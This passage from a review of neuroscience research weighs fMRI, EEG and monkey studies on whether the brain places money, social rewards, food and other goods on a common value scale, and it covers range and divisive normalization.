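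*Neural Correlates of Reward Processing* (Vanova, Aldridge-Waddon and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 people on a version of the task with animated characters. Fast responses earned a video of the participant's character holding a jar of coins, taking part in a group activity, or standing alone. Cues for money activated the putamen on both sides of the brain and cues for social scenes activated it on the right, while neutral cues did not activate the striatum. Direct comparisons of the three cues found no significant differences. This is poor evidence that money and social scenes produce equal activity, because an experiment that did not distinguish either one from a neutral cue is unlikely to detect a difference between them.

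The rewards were also hypothetical, and participants may not have cared much about them. They succeeded on 53.8 percent of trials for money, 49.7 percent for social scenes and 49.5 percent for the character standing alone, and these rates did not differ significantly. People who said they enjoyed treating others well had more activity in the left putamen while waiting for social scenes than for neutral ones, which would fit a signal that follows each person's tastes. But these people also won more of the money trials (r = 0.475), so the questionnaire may partly have identified participants who were trying harder.

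### Learning from smiles and dollars

Izuma and colleagues compared a card game with reading, and the two tasks differ in many ways besides the reward. Lin (2012), in *Neural and Behavioral Investigations of Social Reward Processing*, used the same task for money and social rewards. Twenty-seven women chose repeatedly between pairs of slot machines, and Lin analysed the scans of 22. In one block, they could win or lose a dollar. In the other, they saw a happy, neutral or angry face and heard a word such as "excellent", "desk" or "stupid". The odds were the same in both blocks, and participants had to learn them by trial and error.

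In both blocks, activity in the vmPFC rose with the value of the machines on offer. Of the 40 vmPFC voxels that tracked value in the social block, 37 also tracked it in the money block. The vmPFC also responded to both kinds of outcome. In the striatum, Lin looked for prediction errors, the differences between what people received and what they expected. The money signal was clear, but the face signal appeared only after Lin relaxed the statistical threshold from p < 0.001 to p < 0.005.

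Participants might have taken a happy face merely as a sign that they had picked correctly. Lin therefore included trials with two identical machines, where no choice could be right or wrong. The vmPFC still responded to the outcomes, and the response was about as steep for faces as for money (p = 0.91 for the difference).

This apparent evidence for a common scale depends on how Lin coded the rewards. The worst outcome counted as 0 and the best as 1 in both blocks, so the analysis treated the step from an angry face to a happy one as equal to the step from losing a dollar to winning one. Lin did not ask participants whether they would trade one for the other. Their learning suggests that they cared more about the money. By the tenth time they saw the better machine, they chose it 92 percent of the time for dollars and 72 percent of the time for smiles. Lin notes that the dollar may have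 been more rewarding. If it was, equally steep responses would either count against a common scale or mean that the signal adjusts to the rewards in each block.

### Money for someone else

Generosity is a better way to find an exchange rate, because people will give up some of their own money for another person. In *Activity in ventromedial prefrontal cortex co-varies with revealed social preferences*, Zaki, López and Mitchell (2013) had people choose between money for themselves and money for a partner. Someone who would give up $1 only if the partner gained at least $5 values the partner's dollar at 20 cents. The researchers used these choices to put both people's gains on one scale. In separate trials that offered money to only one of the two, vmPFC activity rose with the converted values.

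The method resembles Levy and Glimcher's with money and food, and it has the same weakness to a greater degree. Suppose offers to each person range evenly from $0 to $10. If a participant values a dollar for the partner at 20 cents, the partner's offers are worth at most $2 to the participant, so nearly all the variation in value comes from the participant's own money. A noiseless signal that did not respond to the partner's money would still have a correlation of 0.98 with the converted values. The strongest evidence for a common scale would be a signal that rose when only the partner's gains increased, one-fifth as steeply as it rose with the participant's own.

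In *Contribution of self- and other-regarding motives to (dis)honesty* (2020), some participants acted mainly on what an outcome was worth to themselves, and others gave more weight to its worth to another person. Part of the vmPFC responded more strongly to whichever value mattered more to the participant (r = 0.49 across 27 people). The study located this area by searching for the correlation, so 0.49 probably overstates its strength. As with the earlier experiment on money and faces, the correlation doesn't establish that the neural exchange rate is right for any one person.

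In *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value*, Piva, Velnoskey and colleagues (2019) tested whether the brain encodes value the same way when people choose for themselves and for someone else. In one experiment, 20 people chose between less money soon and more money later, both for themselves and for another participant who was much more or much less patient. In the other, 21 people chose between safer and riskier amounts for themselves and for a fictional person whose tastes matched their own. Participants in both experiments first had to learn to predict the other person's choices with at least 80 percent accuracy.

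For each trial, Piva and colleagues calculated how much better the chosen option was than the rejected one, according to the tastes of the person who would get the money. As this difference increased, activity rose in the vmPFC and fell in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (dmPFC), which lies higher on the brain's midline. The dmPFC was the only region where they could detect a pattern that carried over between self and other and between the two tasks.

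That fits poorly with the common-currency hypothesis, which predicts that the shared code is in the vmPFC. But the dmPFC code could reflect the difficulty of the choice instead of value. Choices between nearly equal options are hard, and Piva and colleagues' participants took longer over them. Activity that falls as the difference between the options grows therefore also rises with difficulty, and other researchers have linked the dmPFC to conflict between options. A code for difficulty would carry over between people and tasks just as well as one for value.

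The negative result in the vmPFC is also weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it seems. Each experiment was small, and air-filled sinuses often cause scanners to lose signal near the vmPFC. Besides, a person can work out what a stranger would prefer without caring whether the stranger gets it. The hypothesis concerns what an outcome is worth to the person choosing, which is what Zaki and colleagues estimated.

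Jin and colleagues (2022) studied how people learn which partners will cooperate. They found different patterns of activity in the striatum for participants' own outcomes and other people's. The same voxels could still carry a shared code for value, since their activity can reflect both how good an outcome is and who receives it.

### Judging a face or a number

Social and nonsocial choices might also share the process that turns value into a decision. In *A Common Neural Account for Social and Nonsocial Decisions* (2022), Arabadzhiyska, Garrod and colleagues combined fMRI with EEG, which records electrical activity at the scalp with much finer timing than fMRI. Their 31 participants could keep one point or play for two, so playing earned more points on average if the chance of winning was above 50 percent. On half of the 500 trials, participants saw the chance as a number. On the rest, they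 judged from a face how likely that person was to share.

In both cases an electrical signal built up towards the decision, much like the running total in Rangel and Clithero's model. Arabadzhiyska and colleagues traced it to the posterior medial frontal cortex, whose activity was coupled with that of the vmPFC and dmPFC. They suggest that these two areas convert social and nonsocial information into a common currency before the build-up begins.

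Coupling between the areas doesn't show what passes between them. The experiment is good evidence that people weigh a face and a number in a similar way when estimating their chances, but participants won points in both cases, so it didn't compare a social reward with a nonsocial one.

### Pooled studies of social value

A 2019 meta-analysis by Gu and colleagues pooled studies of people anticipating social or monetary rewards, and did not list the vmPFC among the areas shared by both. Timing may explain this, since Vanova and colleagues cite evidence that the vmPFC responds when people receive a reward but not while they wait for it. People in anticipation tasks are also waiting to press a button rather than choosing between options.

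*Common and distinct neural correlates of personal and vicarious reward* (Morelli, Sacchet and Zaki, 2015) pooled 25 studies of vicarious reward, in which people see something good happen to someone else. Vicarious rewards produced activity in the vmPFC that overlapped with activity for people's own rewards. According to *I am happy for us*, the meta-analysis found that the ventral striatum responded selectively to people's own rewards. *Economic and social values in the brain* (2023) concludes from the wider literature that the ventral striatum does respond to other people's rewards, but perhaps less strongly.

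A weaker response to other people's rewards is consistent with a common currency, because most people would rather win $10 than watch a stranger win it. The 25 studies involved strangers, friends and relatives, and people enjoy someone else's win more when they are close to the winner. A fair test would compare a participant's own win with a larger win for someone else that the participant valued equally.

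Yaple and Yu (2020), in *Upward and downward comparisons across monetary and status domains*, pooled studies of people comparing themselves with others. Having more money than someone else activated the striatum, and so did having higher status, which Yaple and Yu regard as partial support for a common currency. But in most of the money studies, people compared sums they were receiving or being offered, so the effect of the comparison is hard to separate from the effect of the amount. In 22 of the 39, they played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the split. An unfair offer in this game is both less than the other player's share and a small amount of money. The status studies mostly avoid this problem.

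The OFC did not fit the same pattern, because it was active both when people had more money than someone else and when they had lower status. If having more money resembles a gain and having lower status resembles a loss, a value signal should have moved in opposite directions in the two cases.

In *A comparative fMRI meta-analysis of altruistic and strategic decisions to give*, Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn (2019) distinguished altruistic from strategic giving. In altruistic giving, the giver gives something up with no prospect of return, as when someone donates to charity or pays to spare another person an electric shock. Strategic giving might benefit the giver later, as when someone entrusts money to a partner who may return more of it. The meta-analysis had full statistical maps, not just peak coordinates, for 28 of its 36 studies.

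| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Studies | Striatum | vmPFC or OFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morelli and colleagues | Own and others' rewards | 25 of others' rewards | Mainly own rewards | Both, in the vmPFC |
| Yaple and Yu | Money and status relative to others | 39 on money, 23 on status | More money and higher status | More money but lower status, in the OFC |
| Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn | Altruistic and strategic giving | 21 altruistic, 15 strategic | Both, but more for strategic | Both, but more for altruistic at the back of the vmPFC |

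The difference between altruistic and strategic giving may have little to do with altruism. Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn point out that the satisfaction of a donation is immediate and fairly certain, while the return on a strategic gift is delayed and depends on what someone else does. Two gambles for money could also differ in timing and certainty.

### How far the evidence reaches in each region

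Studies support an overlap between responses to money and social approval in the striatum, and Wake and Izuma's reanalysis gives weak evidence of a shared code in the left caudate. Participants in the approval experiments did not trade approval for money, so these experiments could not test for a common scale.

The evidence for the vmPFC is less consistent. Overlap is well supported for smiles and for other people's gains. Zaki and colleagues' results suggest a common scale for money that goes to different people, but Piva and colleagues did not find a shared code in the vmPFC. If the same neurons encode the value of both people's gains, a larger study should be able to find a shared code. The best evidence of a code shared between self and other comes from the dmPFC, but that code may represent difficulty rather than value.

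Several of these studies also found differences between the front and back of the vmPFC. Lin's results fit Smith and colleagues' division between trading at the back and experience at the front, since the shared peak for outcomes lay 9 mm in front of the shared peak for the value of the options. However, that gap is barely larger than the 8 mm by which Lin blurred the scans. The area in the honesty study lay another 5 mm forward, but it reflected how people weighed themselves against others, which should involve the back on Smith and colleagues' account.

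A real difference between front and back would not rule out a single signal, because both areas could follow the same value but respond to it by different amounts. Suppose activity rises by 2 units per dollar of value at the back and by 1 unit at the front. A gift worth $3 to the giver then produces 6 units at the back and 3 at the front, and a gift worth $2 produces 4 and 2. The two gifts differ by 2 units at the back but only 1 at the front, so a study is more likely to detect the difference at the back. Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn's finding that altruistic giving engages the back more strongly is therefore compatible with a single signal.

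A reversal would be harder to explain. If one gift produced 6 units of activity at the back and 3 at the front, while another produced 4 and 5, no single value could account for both. The vmPFC would have to represent something besides value, such as how certain the reward was or what the giver expected the other person to do. It could still contain a smaller area with a common scale, which is all that Levy and Glimcher proposed, but researchers could not read value from the average activity of the whole region.

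## Tests that separate value from identity, salience, confidence and choice

Overlap can't establish a shared code, however precisely researchers measure it, because the hundreds of thousands of neurons in a single voxel may include separate groups for food and money. Even neurons that respond to both rewards might track something that usually rises with value, such as excitement or certainty. Researchers look for shared codes by comparing activity patterns across many voxels. They rule out excitement, certainty and similar factors by designing tasks in which these vary independently of value.

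### What a pattern adds

Activity in three neighbouring voxels might rise by 3, 1 and 2 units when a good snack replaces a poor one, and by 1, 3 and 2 units when a large sum of money replaces a small one. Every voxel responds to both rewards and the average rise is 2 units each time, so an ordinary analysis would show complete overlap. Relative to that average, the food pattern is +1, −1, 0 and the money pattern is −1, +1, 0. A decoder trained on the relative food pattern would therefore classify the large sum as low in value and the small sum as high.

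The comparison works only if researchers subtract the average activity first. Otherwise a decoder can succeed because activity rises everywhere for both rewards, which researchers already knew. *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Expectation-Guided Decision-Making* cites an experiment by McNamee and colleagues (2013) that did subtract it. Thirteen people bid up to €4 for food, money and trinkets. In the medial prefrontal cortex, above the underside of the frontal lobe, a decoder trained on one kind of good could tell high bids from low bids for another, in all six combinations. Lower down, in the medial OFC, some patterns predicted the value of only food, towards the back, or only trinkets, towards the front. No area had a code for money alone.

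A bid of zero required no button press, so the decoder might have learned to detect people getting ready to press. When the researchers left out the zero bids, they could still detect the shared code, but only at a more lenient threshold. They also found it in scans from Chib and colleagues' earlier experiment, in which people had to press a button on every trial.

This is better evidence than overlap, though it doesn't establish a common scale. Since people made every bid in euros, the shared code could also represent price. Gross and colleagues (2014), in *Value signals in the prefrontal cortex predict individual preferences across reward categories*, asked people to imagine how much pleasure they would get from snacks and from activities such as sports, which gave them less reason to think about prices. Prefrontal patterns for one category predicted preferences in the other. These patterns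 could still reflect excitement, since imagining a greater pleasure is usually more exciting.

Successful cross-decoding makes separate food and money neurons less likely, but it can't rule them out, because it compares patterns across voxels rather than neurons. Some voxels give a stronger signal than others, for instance because they lie near a large vein. If separate food and money neurons were mixed in the same proportions throughout a region, both groups would produce the same uneven pattern, and cross-decoding would work even if no neuron responded to both rewards.

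### Value by eye and by ear

A decoder trained on pictures may pick up the visual features of valuable things rather than their value. Shuster and Levy tested this in *Common Sense in Choice* (2018) by scanning 26 people as they chose between a sure 10 shekels and a lottery, such as a 45 percent chance of 50 shekels. Participants read some lotteries on a screen and heard others through headphones. Activity at the front of the vmPFC rose with the value of both kinds. A decoder trained on written lotteries could predict the value of spoken ones, and vice versa. Activity in visual cortex also rose with value, but only for written lotteries, and activity in auditory cortex did so only for spoken ones.

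The shared code therefore doesn't depend on how the options are presented. But both formats offered money and used the same numbers. "Seventy-five" is more than "ten" whether a person reads it or hears it, so a region that registered the size of numbers would also pass the test. Shuster's values reflected each person's attitude to risk, but everyone should prefer an 80 percent chance of 75 shekels to a 15 percent chance of 10.

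In *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex*, Dang, Antono and colleagues (2024) had 20 participants choose between two tones, two coloured checkerboards, or a tone and a checkerboard. Participants learned from feedback, rather than from displayed numbers, which option was currently being rewarded. The researchers estimated each option's value from its recent rewards. Activity in the vmPFC tracked value for both sights and sounds, while areas in the lateral and posterior OFC tracked it for only one of the two senses, and an exploratory pattern analysis gave consistent results.

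Dang and colleagues also ran a control task with the same tones, checkerboards and feedback colours, but the colours now signalled whether to switch or repeat the last choice, so participants had no values to learn. The sense-specific value signals in the OFC were absent in this task, so they don't simply reflect hearing a tone or seeing a checkerboard. Shuster and Levy had found sense-specific signals only in the sensory areas. This may be because they gave participants the odds and prize for each lottery, while Dang and colleagues' participants had to remember which sight or sound had been rewarded.

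Defenders of a common currency can easily accept this arrangement. Levy and Glimcher had already suggested that separate networks value each kind of reward and then converge on a shared one. One complication is that Dang and colleagues found influence in both directions between the vmPFC, the OFC and the sensory areas, rather than a one-way conversion of specific values into a general one.

### Which reward is coming

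Some activity in the OFC reflects what a reward is rather than how much it is worth. Klein-Flügge, Barron and colleagues (2013), in *Segregated encoding of reward-identity and stimulus-reward associations in human orbitofrontal cortex*, used the fact that neurons usually respond less strongly when the same thing comes up twice in a row. Two different symbols predicted each food reward, so a weaker response when one symbol followed the other would mean that the neurons register the food itself. The researchers found this weaker response in the OFC while controlling for how much the foods were worth.

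*Neural Mechanisms Underlying Expectation-Guided Decision-Making* describes a related experiment by Howard and colleagues (2015), who separated identity from value. For each participant, they chose a sweet and a savoury food smell that were equally pleasant, so the two had different identities but the same value. They also made a weaker, less pleasant version of each, which lowered its value but kept its identity. A different symbol predicted each of the four smells. Activity patterns in the lateral OFC distinguished sweet from savoury, and patterns in the medial OFC distinguished more pleasant from less pleasant, whether the smell was sweet or savoury.

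A common scale can exist alongside identity signals like these, but its defenders have to stop treating activity anywhere in the OFC as a sign of value.

A result from the midbrain is harder for defenders of the common-currency hypothesis to accommodate. Many neuroscientists interpret dopamine signals there as reflecting how much better or worse a reward is than expected. In *Identity prediction errors in the human midbrain update reward-identity expectations*, the same part of the midbrain responded both to a change in value and to an unexpected swap of one reward for another of equal value. Separate groups of neurons within that area could explain this, as they could explain any overlap. But defenders can no longer assume that an error signal in the midbrain measures only surprise about value.

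Identity also appears to influence what people choose. Witkowski, Henein and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-specific reward expectations in orbitofrontal cortex guide goal-directed choices*, taught 30 hungry people that some symbols predicted one food smell and others predicted a second, about equally pleasant smell. In a later game, participants chose between two planets, each offering one of the smells. Just before the choice, they saw two of the symbols. When both symbols predicted the same smell, people tended to pick the planet that offered it, and the size of this bias was unrelated to any difference in how pleasant they found the two smells.

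When the symbols predicted different smells, the pattern in the lateral OFC beforehand predicted which smell the person would choose. This finding is less secure because the p-value was 0.009 in the main analysis but 0.054 when Witkowski and colleagues used the other participants' scans to decide which voxels to examine in each person.

*Wanting this, not that* (Charbonneau and Rich, 2026) compares the effect to a child who spots a burger restaurant from the car and wants a burger, even though the food at home may be just as good. A defender of the common-currency hypothesis could reply that seeing the restaurant briefly makes a burger worth more to the child. That may be right, but if the choice is the only evidence for the higher value, the same reply could explain any choice. Experimenters could check by asking for bids immediately after the symbols appear. If people bid more for the smell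 they have just been reminded of, a common currency can explain their choices. If their choices shift but their bids don't, identity must influence choice in some way other than through value.

### Good, bad or merely important

Bartra and colleagues' meta-analysis found a U-shaped response in parts of the striatum but included too few studies of penalties to show clearly whether the vmPFC responds the same way. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category during anticipation* tested both regions with rewards and punishments in the same people. Eighteen participants saw shapes that predicted winning money, losing money, seeing a pleasant face or getting an electric shock on the ankle. Each outcome had four strengths, with wins ranging from $1 to $100, and followed its shape a third of the time.

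Participants rated the pleasantness of each shape from 1 to 9. The researchers used this rating to measure value and its squared distance from 5, the neutral point, to measure salience. Shapes rated 2 and 8 therefore differ greatly in value but both have a salience of 9. Activity in the vmPFC rose with value (p = 0.022) but not significantly with salience (p = 0.29). Activity in the ventral striatum rose with both value (p = 0.006) and salience (p = 0.003).

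The result also bears on whether vmPFC activity falls as punishments get worse or stays flat. A response that rose with rewards but stayed flat for punishments would correlate with both value and salience, because salience also rises with the size of a reward. The analysis found an effect of value but not of salience, which counts against a flat response to punishments, though with 18 people it could easily have missed a modest effect of salience.

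Salience is therefore only a minor problem for claims that the vmPFC encodes value. But defenders of the common-currency hypothesis can't simply treat ventral striatum activity as a measure of value, because it could be equally high for a large win and a painful shock.

Activity patterns in both regions also carried information about which of the four kinds of outcome was coming. The researchers consider their findings strong support for a common currency. However, the participants only gave ratings and never had to decide how many dollars they would pay to avoid a shock, so the experiment doesn't show that the vmPFC puts shocks and dollars on a common scale.

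### Being sure of a rating

A person who gives a film 0 or 10 usually has little doubt about it, but a 5 can mean "average" or "no idea", so confidence tends to be highest at the two ends of a rating scale. In *Automatic integration of confidence in the brain valuation signal*, Lebreton and colleagues (2015) analysed three sets of brain scans from people rating things. Activity in the vmPFC rose with the rating and also with the square of the rating's distance from the middle of the scale, which they used as a stand-in for confidence. Nobody had asked the participants how confident they were.

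The study of shocks and faces used the same quantity, squared distance from the middle, to measure salience. That study found no significant effect of it in the vmPFC, but Lebreton and colleagues did, so the two results are in tension whatever the quantity represents. Researchers have to ask people how sure they are to distinguish confidence from salience, because the formula can't separate them.

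Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino (2021), in *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior*, asked thirty people to rate how useful 120 objects would be for a particular purpose and how confident they were in each rating. Confidence was again higher towards the ends of the scale. It also helped to predict which objects people chose, even after accounting for usefulness, so it isn't merely a by-product of filling in a rating scale.

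A signal that mixed value with confidence could lead to the wrong choice. If activity equaled the rating plus 0.2 times its squared distance from 5, a snack rated 3 would produce 3.8 units and a snack rated 1 would produce 4.2. Someone who chose the snack with the stronger signal would take the one they detested over the one they mildly disliked.

Defenders can partly explain why a value region also responds to confidence. Lebreton and colleagues treat confidence as a second valuation, of the judgement rather than the item, and other neurons might separate value and confidence. But Levy and Glimcher's condition that equally desirable offers produce equal activity can then hold only for offers a person is equally sure about. That matters for comparisons between kinds of reward, because people are probably surer what $5 is worth to them than what an unfamiliar food is worth.

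### Choosing the worst

In nearly all of these experiments, people try to get the item they like best, so a signal for an item's value would look the same as a signal for how well it fits the task. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, separated the two by asking people to choose the best of four products in some blocks and the worst in others.

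Someone choosing the worst of four products rated 8, 7, 7 and 2 picks the 2, which is 5.33 points below the average of the others. A signal that tracks how rewarding the chosen item is compared with the others should be strongly negative, while one that tracks how well it fits the goal should be strongly positive, just as it would be for someone choosing the best of four products rated 8, 3, 3 and 2.

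Frömer and colleagues scanned 30 people as they looked for either the best or the worst item in a set, and examined the vmPFC and ventral striatum as one network. The network's activity rose with how well the chosen item fitted the goal relative to the other items, but was not significantly related to how rewarding it was relative to them. Activity also rose with the average reward of the whole set under both goals. The signals for relative fit and overall reward were in different parts of the striatum.

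Response times also depended on the goal. Earlier studies had found that people choose faster when all the options are good, which many researchers attributed to the pull of reward. Frömer and colleagues found the same effect when people chose the best item, but it reversed when they chose the worst. The choices people made in the scanner were hypothetical, which might have shifted their attention from the products to the instructions. In a follow-up outside the scanner, people received one of the products based on their choices, and the goal still explained their response times.

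Castegnetti and colleagues changed the goal without asking anyone to choose something bad. Participants imagined they had crashed on a desert island and could use objects from the wreck either to light a fire (a wooden chair, for example) or to anchor a boat (a safe). During choices, vmPFC activity rose with how much more useful the chosen object was than the alternative for the current goal. It was unrelated to the object's usefulness for the other goal and to its monetary value.

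The monetary comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants estimated how much money each object was worth, not how much they wanted it. Someone can know that a gold watch is expensive without wanting one. Frömer and colleagues asked people to rate how much they would like to have each product, so their study is the better test of whether the signal follows personal preference.

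Castegnetti and colleagues also report that a decoder could predict usefulness from vmPFC patterns regardless of the goal. The vmPFC may thus have a shared code for usefulness to the current goal, whether that goal involves a fire or an anchor. In parts of the experiment where people only imagined using an object, average vmPFC activity didn't track usefulness, but objects of similar usefulness still produced similar patterns, which an analysis of average activity alone would have missed.

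Unlike some other studies, *Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations* didn't find that goals reshape vmPFC activity. vmPFC patterns predicted the overall value of options in both social and food choices, but changing people's goals didn't change the accuracy of these predictions. This counts against the idea that the vmPFC represents a feature such as healthiness more strongly when that feature matters more. The vmPFC could still carry a signal for overall value that takes the goal into account, because a decoder can predict values equally accurately before and after they change.

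The common-currency hypothesis is compatible with these findings if the currency measures how good an option is for the current purpose, which is the quantity needed to make a choice. High activity in the vmPFC and ventral striatum then no longer means that a person wants the option, since both regions also respond when someone correctly picks the product they like least. The signal for overall reward fits the older interpretation better, but it describes the whole set of options, so it can't be used to choose among them.

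### A build-up that may be an artefact

Even if the brain places options on a common scale, it still has to compare them. In Rangel and Clithero's model, a running total climbs until it reaches a limit, and then the person chooses. Researchers using EEG thought they had found such a total in the centroparietal positivity, a voltage over the upper back of the head that grows before people respond.

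The model predicts that activity just before the response will be higher for hard choices than for easy ones, even though it rises more slowly. Suppose the limit is 10, and the total climbs by 20 units per second in an easy choice and by 10 in a hard one. A fifth of a second before the response, the total is 6 in the easy choice and 8 in the hard one. Several studies reported this pattern of activity.

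Frömer, Nassar and colleagues (2024), in *Common neural choice signals can emerge artefactually amid multiple distinct value signals*, looked for a running total in the brain activity of 39 people who had up to four seconds to choose between two products. They found two kinds of activity. One peaked about 0.7 seconds after the products appeared and was stronger when people liked the pair as a whole. The other preceded the button press and depended on how difficult the choice was. Neither behaved like a running total. The activity before the press peaked more than half a second too early and was higher for easy choices. In a second experiment with another 39 people, the voltage before the press was again higher for easy choices than for hard ones.

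Their explanation for the earlier results begins with a brief wave about 350 milliseconds after any picture appears. Researchers who study choice usually line up their recordings at the button press and average them. If three fast responses come 500, 600 and 700 milliseconds after the picture, the waves fall 150, 250 and 350 milliseconds before the press and average into a steep hump. If three slow responses come at 800, 1,000 and 1,200 milliseconds, the waves fall 450, 650 and 850 milliseconds before the press and average into a low, wide hump that starts earlier.

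If a second wave accompanies every button press, the averages look like a running total that climbs quickly in easy choices and slowly in hard ones, even though the brain produces the same two waves every time. A real running total should always peak near the press, but the peaks that Frömer and colleagues recorded moved further from the press as people took longer, which is a sign of an artefact.

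Because the delay between picture and press varies from trial to trial, a statistical model can estimate both waves at once:

voltage = response to the picture + response to the button press + noise

Each response starts from its own event and has its own shape over time. Frömer and colleagues fitted this kind of model to data from four earlier experiments. In one, 21 people chose between snacks and had to answer within 1.25 seconds. In the others, 40 people searched for an odd object, 17 compared the contrast of two patterns and 17 judged whether a display was more red or more blue. The usual analysis found the apparent running total before the press in all four data sets, but it was not significant in any of them when the model separated the two responses.

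Frömer and colleagues leave open the possibility that the brain keeps a running total. In their simulations, when the time people need to move their hand varies a lot, the model can assign a real total to the picture instead of the press. A pattern in the search experiment might be an example of this, and the contrast experiment was ambiguous. They also cite a study in which people watched for an image to fade. When the researchers briefly made the image stronger, the voltage dipped and then climbed again, which is hard to explain by overlapping waves.

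The artefact could undermine any claim that rests on a build-up before a response, including Arabadzhiyska and colleagues' finding that the same build-up precedes decisions about faces and about numbers. Frömer and colleagues didn't reanalyse that finding, and until someone does, it is uncertain evidence of a shared decision process. The artefact doesn't affect the finding that vmPFC activity rises with bids, or the success of cross-decoding, because neither depends on the shape of a wave over a few hundred milliseconds.

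Earlier fMRI work by some of the same researchers had found that activity in parts of the brain's valuation network tracks how much people like a set of options, whether or not they are choosing from it. Defenders of the common-currency hypothesis predicted such an automatic value signal, but they can't assume that choices depend on it. For example, the pleasure someone feels on seeing a tray of cakes may play no part in deciding which cake to take.

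Even a signal tied to the choice may not involve a value for each option. Suppose a hard task pays $10 and an easy one pays $6, and a person finds the effort as bad as losing $5 and $2 respectively. Someone who values each option separately gets $5 for the hard task and $4 for the easy one, a difference of $1. Someone who compares one attribute at a time sees $4 more pay and $3 more effort, which also favours the hard task by $1. Brain activity that tracked this difference would look the same in both people, although only the first had worked out what each option was worth.

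Le Houcq Corbi and Soutschek (2024), in *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions*, used people's choices and brain scans to test whether they value each option as a whole or compare options one attribute at a time. Activity in the striatum matched whichever strategy best explained the individual's behaviour. A drug that blocks dopamine made people rely less on their usual strategy, which suggests that the reward system helps to carry it out. For people who compare attributes, defenders of the common-currency hypothesis would have to give up the claim that the striatum holds a value for each option. They could still say that pay and effort must eventually be converted to a shared unit, because otherwise people could not weigh a difference in one against a difference in the other.

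### Training a preference

Cue-approach training changes people's choices without changing the goods. Schonberg and colleagues (2014) showed people pictures of snacks and had them press a button whenever a tone sounded. The tone always came with the same snacks, and pressing the button earned nothing. Afterwards, people chose between pairs of snacks they had bid similar amounts for before the training. When they liked both, they tended to choose the one that had come with the tone, and vmPFC activity during the choice reflected the new preference.

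Hayden and Niv cite such results as evidence against value signals, but defenders of value signals can reply that the training made the snacks worth more to those people. Alternatively, the tone may have taught people to pay attention to certain snacks, which would increase both the brain response to those snacks and the chance of choosing them.

A common scale makes the two explanations testable. If training has raised a snack's value from $2 to $2.50, the person should now prefer it to $2.25 in cash, and also to a trinket for which they would pay $2.25. The vmPFC response should increase by as much as it would for an extra 50 cents. If people choose the trained snack over other snacks but not over the cash or the trinket, attention is the better explanation, and the extra vmPFC activity does not measure value. If all these predictions hold, the result is consistent with the hypothesis,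 but its defenders must accept that pressing a button at the sound of a tone can change how much a person values something.

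## Whether the scale stays fixed when the options change

Comparing the extra vmPFC response to a trained snack with the response to an extra 50 cents makes sense only if an extra 50 cents always changes activity by the same amount. That is doubtful because neurons can fire only so fast, and the same person may choose between goods worth a few dollars on one occasion and thousands of dollars on another, according to a summary of research at Washington University in St. Louis.

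If a neuron fires between 0 and 50 times per second and its fixed scale runs up to $10,000, each dollar adds 0.005 impulses per second. A $4 coffee would then produce one more impulse than a $3 coffee every 200 seconds, and firing rates vary randomly by far more than that. If the neuron instead used its whole range for coffees worth up to $5, each dollar would add 10 impulses per second.

### Two ways to rescale

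Under range normalization, a neuron's response depends on where a value falls within the range of values currently available. Padoa-Schioppa (2010) used a formula of this kind for neurons in the monkey OFC:

firing rate = c₀ + R × (V ÷ ΔV)

Here V is the value of the option, ΔV is the width of the range of values on offer (which starts at zero), c₀ is the firing rate for a worthless option, and R is the most that value can add to that rate. A $4 item adds 4/8 of R when offers run from $0 to $8, but only 4/16 of R when they run from $0 to $16.

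Someone who worked out the scale in the first setting and assumed it was fixed would misread the second. They would take 0.25 to mean $2 and conclude that the person now liked the original item half as much, even though the person would still pay $4 for it. They would also think an $8 item in the second setting was worth the same as a $4 item in the first, because both produce 0.5.

Divisive normalization depends on the other things on offer at the same moment:

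activity for item i = R × vᵢ ÷ (σ + v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

In this formula, vᵢ is the value of item i, R is the maximum activity, and the sum in the denominator covers all n items on offer, including i. The positive constant σ determines how soon activity levels off as values rise. If σ is $4, a $4 item on its own produces 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5 of the maximum. If an $8 item is also on offer, the $4 item produces 4/(4 + 4 + 8), or 0.25 of the maximum.

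Neither kind of rescaling has to change the choice. In the last example, the $8 item produces a signal of 0.5 and the $4 item 0.25, so the better item's signal is still twice as strong. The ratio stays the same because the formula divides both values by the same number. If the brain divided the value of snacks by one number and the value of money by another, the worse option could produce the stronger signal.

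### One juice beside another

In 1999 Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz reported neurons in the monkey OFC that responded more strongly to a better reward than to a worse one. Hayden and Niv, who call this the original finding of value neurons in the OFC, stress that the pattern held only within a pair of rewards. The response to the same reward, B, was weak when the alternative was a better reward, A, and strong when the alternative was a worse one, C, so these neurons didn't have a fixed scale.

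The neurons may have signalled only which reward the monkey preferred. Range normalization could also produce the result if the monkey was offered A and B in one block of trials and B and C in another. If the rewards are worth 6, 3 and 1, B is halfway up the range in the first block (3/6) and at the top in the second (3/3). Mixing the pairs within a block separates the two explanations, because the range stays the same while B is still the better reward in some trials and the worse in others.

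Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007) reported such an experiment in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*. According to Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007), monkeys chose between pairs drawn from three juices, in amounts that varied from trial to trial. A neuron's response to juice B typically did not depend on whether the other juice was A or C. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad concluded that OFC neurons encode "economic value, not relative preference".

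They also suggested that this property, called menu invariance, might explain why choices are transitive (free of circular preferences), since each juice has the same value whatever the alternative. Divisive normalization across the two juices predicts a weaker response to B when it is offered with A than when it is offered with C, so menu invariance is evidence against that formula for these neurons.

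Padoa-Schioppa reported in 2009 that value neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) adapt to the range of values. The analysis covered 937 responses that varied with the value of an offered juice and 817 that varied with the value of the chosen juice. The value ranges were 2 to 10 units wide, but the span of firing rates did not differ significantly across them. One unit of value therefore changed the firing rate about five times as much in the narrowest range as in the widest.

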